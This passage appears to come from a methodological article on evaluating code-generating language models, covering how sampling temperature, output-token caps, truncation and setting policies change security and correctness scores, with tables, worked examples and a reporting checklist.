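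Evaluators also have to sample at the temperature people will use. Suppose a flaw depends on a single choice between two tokens, and the model picks the insecure one 2% of the time at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduces that chance to about one in 280 million. An evaluator sampling at 0.2 would almost certainly miss the flaw, while users of an assistant running at 1 would get it in about one of every 50 programs.

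Security flaws often appear in some runs but not others. In the repeated runs at a temperature of 1.0, Flood found that 13.8% of tests received full marks in one run and zero in another. In some of these tests, a model writing code to read XML files switched off a dangerous feature in one run but left it on in the next.

SALLM's results show that the number of samples can change the conclusion. The table gives the share of prompts for which the security tests found a vulnerability in one program, and the share for which they found one in at least one of five programs.

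| Model and temperature | One program | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B, T = 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| CodeGen-2B, T = 1.0 | 37.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-3.5, T = 0 | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-3.5, T = 1.0 | 44.8% | 60.2% |

The higher temperature looks safer when measured on a single program but more dangerous when measured on five, because sampling produces flaws on prompts where the greedy program has none. The five-program measure better reflects the risk when several developers send the same request or one developer regenerates an answer until it works.

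How much a rare flaw matters also depends on what an attacker could do with it. Prompt Exposure, a severity metric proposed in 2025, combines a vulnerability's severity with the chance that the model generates it and the wording of the prompt that leads to it. One greedy answer isn't enough to estimate even a simplified version of this metric, severity multiplied by chance. A flaw with a severity of 9 out of 10 and a 2% chance of appearing would score 0.18, and one with a severity of 5 and a 40% chance would score 2. A greedy run replaces each chance with 0 or 1, so the more severe flaw would score either 0 or 9.

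## How to compare models that need different settings

An evaluator comparing a model that writes 60,000 tokens per task with one that writes 600 has to decide what to keep equal. There are three reasonable policies, and each suits a different question.

| Policy | What each model gets | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared settings | The same temperature, filters and output cap | How do the models differ when nothing else changes? |
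| Recommended settings | The developer's recommended values or defaults | What will a typical user get? |
| Tuned settings | The best values found with an equal search budget | How well can each model do? |

### Shared settings

Shared settings work best for comparing closely related models. Suppose a team fine-tunes an open model to write safer code and compares it with the original on the same serving engine. Both versions have the same tokenizer and chat template, so the same temperature and output-token limit affect them almost equally. If the new version scores higher, the fine-tuning is the likely cause.

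The same temperature or output-token limit can affect unrelated models differently. Temperature divides the token scores, so its effect depends on how far apart those scores are. If the scores of a model's top two tokens differ by 1, a temperature of 1 gives the higher-scoring token a 73% chance of being chosen over the other. If another model's scores are all twice as large, the gap is 2 and the chance is 88%. The first model would need a temperature of 0.5 to match that. A shared output-token limit has a similar problem, because one model may use thousands of tokens for thinking while another uses none.

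Even a shared harness can favour one model. Gao and colleagues found that the standard LiveCodeBench evaluator mishandled Python's `sys.stdin.buffer.readline()`, returning the first line of the input on every call. The evaluator failed 86% of the programs that used this method, compared with 18% of the others. Running the programs properly raised GPT-5.6-Terra's score by 8.4 points but left Claude Fable 5's unchanged, because Fable 5 never used the method.

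Evaluators can no longer choose a shared temperature for the leading commercial models, because the models' APIs reject or ignore custom values. The only temperature these models still share is their default of 1.0. An evaluator could run open models at 1.0 as well, but that is far above the 0.15 recommended for Mistral Small 3.2, and the models' default sampling filters would still differ.

In *FEM-Bench*, Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 33 coding tasks in computational mechanics, such as calculating how a frame bends under a load. They set temperature to 0.1 where they could, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini did not allow it. When they ran three of the models five times per task, Claude Opus 4.5 passed some runs and failed others on 13 tasks at 0.1. GPT-5 did so on nine tasks at its fixed temperature, so the lower temperature did not make Claude more consistent than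 GPT-5.

Mohammadzadeh and colleagues say that a temperature of 0.1 is within the range that providers recommend for code, but Google advised keeping Gemini 3 Pro at its default of 1.0. Gemini 3 Pro still solved the most tasks in the main run, 29 of 33. Its score at 1.0 could be higher or lower.

### Recommended settings

Testing each model at its recommended settings suits someone who is choosing a model and will probably leave the settings alone. Yang and colleagues come close to this in their code-reasoning study. They ran the reasoning models at a higher temperature than the older models and gave them no examples. They gave the older models worked examples and asked them to reason step by step.

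The scores therefore measure each model together with its set-up. On one set of generated programs, o3-mini scored 98.7% and QwQ-32B scored 98.1%, a difference too small to rank them.

This policy works only if the recommendations are good. A developer may choose a default to save money or to suit ordinary conversation, and may never have tested it on secure code. Defaults also differ in effort level. Gao and colleagues ran the GPT-5.6 models at medium effort and Claude Fable 5 at high effort, which are the defaults set by OpenAI and Anthropic. One pass through their 100 problems cost $3.41 for GPT-5.6-Terra and $61.11 for Fable 5, which scored 9.6 points higher.

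Scores at default settings fairly represent what a user gets without changing anything, as long as the cost appears next to the score. They don't show how much of the gap GPT-5.6-Terra could close at a higher effort setting.

### Tuned settings

Tuning the settings makes sense for a company that will run one model on the same job for months. The evaluator tries several configurations of each model on a set of tuning tasks, then runs each model's best configuration on separate test tasks.

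Choosing a model's settings on the same tasks used to report its score would inflate that score. Suppose 12 configurations are equally good and each measured score has independent noise of 1.5 points. The highest of the 12 scores will be about 2.4 points too high on average. With three configurations, the expected inflation is 1.3 points. An open model offers many combinations of temperature and filters, while a commercial model may offer only a few effort levels, so the inflation would tend to favour the open model.

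An equal search budget also needs a unit, such as the number of programs or the amount of money. By Gao and colleagues' figures, generating the same number of programs costs about 149 times as much with Claude Fable 5 as with GPT-5.6-Luna, so giving each model the same amount of money allows Luna a far larger search. Either unit is defensible, but the choice can change the result.

A tuned score also depends on which settings the search included. If the highest cap in the search is 4,096 tokens, a model that needs 10,000 will still do badly. Most users never tune these settings, so the model with the highest tuned score may not be the one that works best for them.

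### One comparison under all three policies

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 coding tasks, each with functional and security tests, and generates one program per task. Model A answers directly, and Model B generates reasoning before answering. Both are open, so the evaluator can control every setting.

The shared settings are a temperature of zero and a cap of 4,096 output tokens. Model A's developers recommend a temperature of 0.7 and a cap of 8,192 tokens, and model B's recommend a temperature of 0.6 and a cap of 32,768. Tuning on separate tasks, with the recommended caps, gives temperatures of 0.2 for model A and 0.8 for model B.

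| Policy | A: working | A: working and secure | B: working | B: working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 700 | 490 | 450 | 360 |
| Recommended | 660 | 462 | 780 | 624 |
| Tuned | 720 | 504 | 800 | 640 |

A's share of programs that both work and are secure is 13 points higher than B's with shared settings, but B's is higher by about 16 points with recommended settings and 14 with tuned ones. The margin of error on each difference is about 4.3 points, even without pairing the results by task, so chance doesn't explain the reversal.

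The shared and recommended runs differ in both temperature and cap. To separate their effects, the evaluator repeats the shared run with a cap of 32,768 tokens and keeps the temperature at zero. Model A's score stays at 49% because none of its responses had reached the lower cap. Model B's score rises from 36% to 59%, so the low cap was enough to reverse the ranking.

Model B produces more programs that are both secure and working when it has enough tokens to finish, but Model A is the better choice under a limit of 4,096 tokens. Model B is therefore not better under all three policies.

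Under every policy, 70% of A's working programs are secure, compared with 80% of B's. The low cap probably removed B's programs for the harder tasks, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison using only tasks for which both models wrote a working program. If B is still ahead, the difference is unlikely to come from the mix of tasks.

### A quick check for truncation

An evaluator who can't rerun the models with a higher output-token limit can estimate the effect of truncation from existing results. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, did this for nine open models on four kinds of task, such as refusing harmful requests and following precise instructions. For each of the 36 pairs of model and task, they multiplied the truncation rate by the gap in pass rate between cut-off and finished responses. They flagged any product of at least 0.04, or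 four percentage points.

The output-token cap cut off 22.9% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's responses to harmful requests, and these passed 44 percentage points less often than the finished ones. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.229 × 0.44 = 0.10, the only value Wang and colleagues flagged. They attribute it to the model looping on unusual Unicode characters rather than to a cap that was too low. On the same task, Qwen3-8B was just under the threshold for flagging, at 0.118 × 0.32 = 0.038.

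To see what this calculation assumes, write r for the truncation rate in the earlier formula, where a_c and a_t are the accuracy of the finished and cut-off responses. The measured score is then

(1 − r) a_c + r a_t = a_c − r(a_c − a_t)

The product r(a_c − a_t) is therefore how much the score would rise if the cut-off responses passed as often as the finished ones. In the shared run above, the cap cut off half of Model B's responses. Of the finished responses, 72% passed, and none of the cut-off ones did, so the product is 0.36 and the predicted score is 72%. The actual score at the higher cap was only 59%, because the tasks whose responses were cut off were harder.

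For this reason, the product will often overstate the loss on code. In Gao and colleagues' study, 7% of Qwen3.8-27B's responses contained no code, and the rest passed 71.8% of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimated loss of five percentage points, but almost doubling the cap raised accuracy by 3.2 points.

The loss can be larger than the product, which Wang and colleagues call a worst-case bound. If every cut-off response would have passed with a higher token limit, the score would rise by r(1 − a_t), which is 50 points for Model B. The product can also be small when truncation is severe. If a model passed only 5% of the tasks it finished on a very hard benchmark and the cap cut off 60% of its responses, the product would be 0.03 and the check would not flag it.

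The threshold of 0.04 comes from the noise in Wang and colleagues' difficulty estimates. When code models are being compared, it is more useful to compare the product with the gap between their scores. A product of 0.03 is too small to matter if one model leads by 20 points, but it could account for all of a two-point lead.

### What to report

*FEM-Bench* is a good example of disclosure because it lists the settings of each model separately. Five of its ten rows are below.

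| Model | Effort | Temperature | Default output budget | Highest budget allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | High | 0.1 | 32,000 | 65,536 |
| GPT-5 | High | Not set | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not set | 0.1 | 24,000 | 32,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not set | 0.1 | 6,000 | 8,192 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Not set | 0.1 | 8,000 | 16,384 |

This table can help a reader spot possible problems. GPT-5 had 15,000 tokens for high-effort thinking and the answer combined, while OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues intended the default budgets to be large enough for every task, but the table doesn't include the truncation rates needed to confirm that they were. In the main run, GPT-5 solved three fewer tasks than GPT-5 Mini, which had the same budget. Either truncation or chance could explain the difference.

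The repeated runs show how much chance can affect a comparison. With one attempt per task, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28 tasks and GPT-5 solved 22, a gap of 18 percentage points. Over five attempts per task, Claude succeeded 78.2% of the time and GPT-5 74.5%, a gap of 3.7 points.

Each of the ways in which settings distort a score suggests something to report. Together they make a short list.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
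|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider and test dates | The model and its defaults can change behind the same name |
| Settings requested and settings applied | An API or gateway may ignore or change a value |
| Output cap and truncation rate for each model | They show how much the cap could have lowered the score |
| Treatment of cut-off answers | Counting them as secure or as failures can reverse a ranking |
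| Samples per task | One greedy program and an average over ten samples measure different things |
| Interval on each score and on the differences | Small leads may be chance |
| Result of a second run at a higher cap | It shows whether the cap was too low or the model fails to stop |

The list should also include the harness version and its rule for extracting code, given what Gao and colleagues found in the LiveCodeBench evaluator.

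Requested settings can differ from applied ones, even in careful papers. Gao and colleagues report a temperature of 0.2 for their single-call runs, but the GPT-5.6 models ran with reasoning on, and OpenAI's recent models generally don't accept a custom temperature in that mode. The 0.2 setting therefore probably didn't apply to every model.

The full list fits in a few sentences. For Model B under recommended settings, an evaluator could write: "We ran version 1.2 on our own server on 10–12 November. We used temperature 0.6 and a cap of 32,768 output tokens, and confirmed both in the server log. The cap cut off 4% of responses, which we counted as failures. The model wrote one program for each of 1,000 tasks, and 62.4% of the programs, plus or minus 3.0 points, were working and secure. With a cap of 65,536 tokens, the figure was 63.0%."

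Existing guidelines cover parts of this list. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir, Arora and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to report the exact model version, its configuration and the date of the experiment. They also recommend including an open model as a baseline, which other researchers can still run after a provider has shut down the commercial models. Their eight guidelines also cover prompts and human validation, but none is specifically about truncation.

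For the intervals, evaluators can use Miller's recommendations and the NIST guide, which both cover uncertainty in detail. Miller also recommends reporting the correlations between models' scores, which are not on the list above. An evaluator who follows the software-engineering guidelines and Miller's advice would cover most of the list, but could still leave out the truncation rate, the treatment of cut-off answers and the second run.

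### When money is short

Most items on the list take almost no extra work. The harness already has the settings it requested, and the stop reason in each response is enough to calculate the truncation rate. The repeated samples and the second run take much more compute.

A small evaluator could reasonably object that it can't afford these. At the prices Gao and colleagues used, five passes through 100 hard problems cost about $2 with GPT-5.6-Luna but $306 with Claude Fable 5. A single Fable 5 pass through 1,000 such problems would cost about $611.

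The cheapest useful alternative is to generate one program per task at the recommended settings and spend any remaining money on more tasks. New tasks reduce the margin of error more than repeated attempts do, according to the variance formula. With only 100 tasks and one program per task, the margin on the difference between two models that score about 80% is about 11 points before pairing their results by task. A paper with so little data can report a large gap but should not rank models with similar scores.

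Generating extra responses only for items with mixed results can also save money. Wang and colleagues planned 40 responses per model for each item but began with 14. They generated the other 26 only if at least one of the nine models had passed the item in some responses and failed it in others. This saved 15% on average, and between 3.5% and 33.5% depending on the kind of task.

The method can bias the recorded pass rate when the first batch is very small. Suppose an evaluator samples two programs, stops if both pass or both fail, and otherwise keeps sampling until the true rate is clear. If the model passes a task 80% of the time, the first two programs will both pass 64% of the time, both fail 4% of the time and split 32% of the time. The average recorded rate is then 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.896, almost ten points too high.

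The second run can also take little compute. An evaluator who starts with a high cap can get the result for a lower one by truncating the stored responses at the lower cap, as Gao and colleagues did. An evaluator who has already used a low cap with an open model can feed each unfinished response back in and let the model continue, which takes little more compute than generating the extra tokens.

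When a commercial model hides its thinking, the evaluator usually can't continue a response that the token cap cut off. The evaluator can instead rerun a random sample of perhaps 50 tasks at a higher cap, drawn from all the tasks rather than just those whose responses hit the cap.
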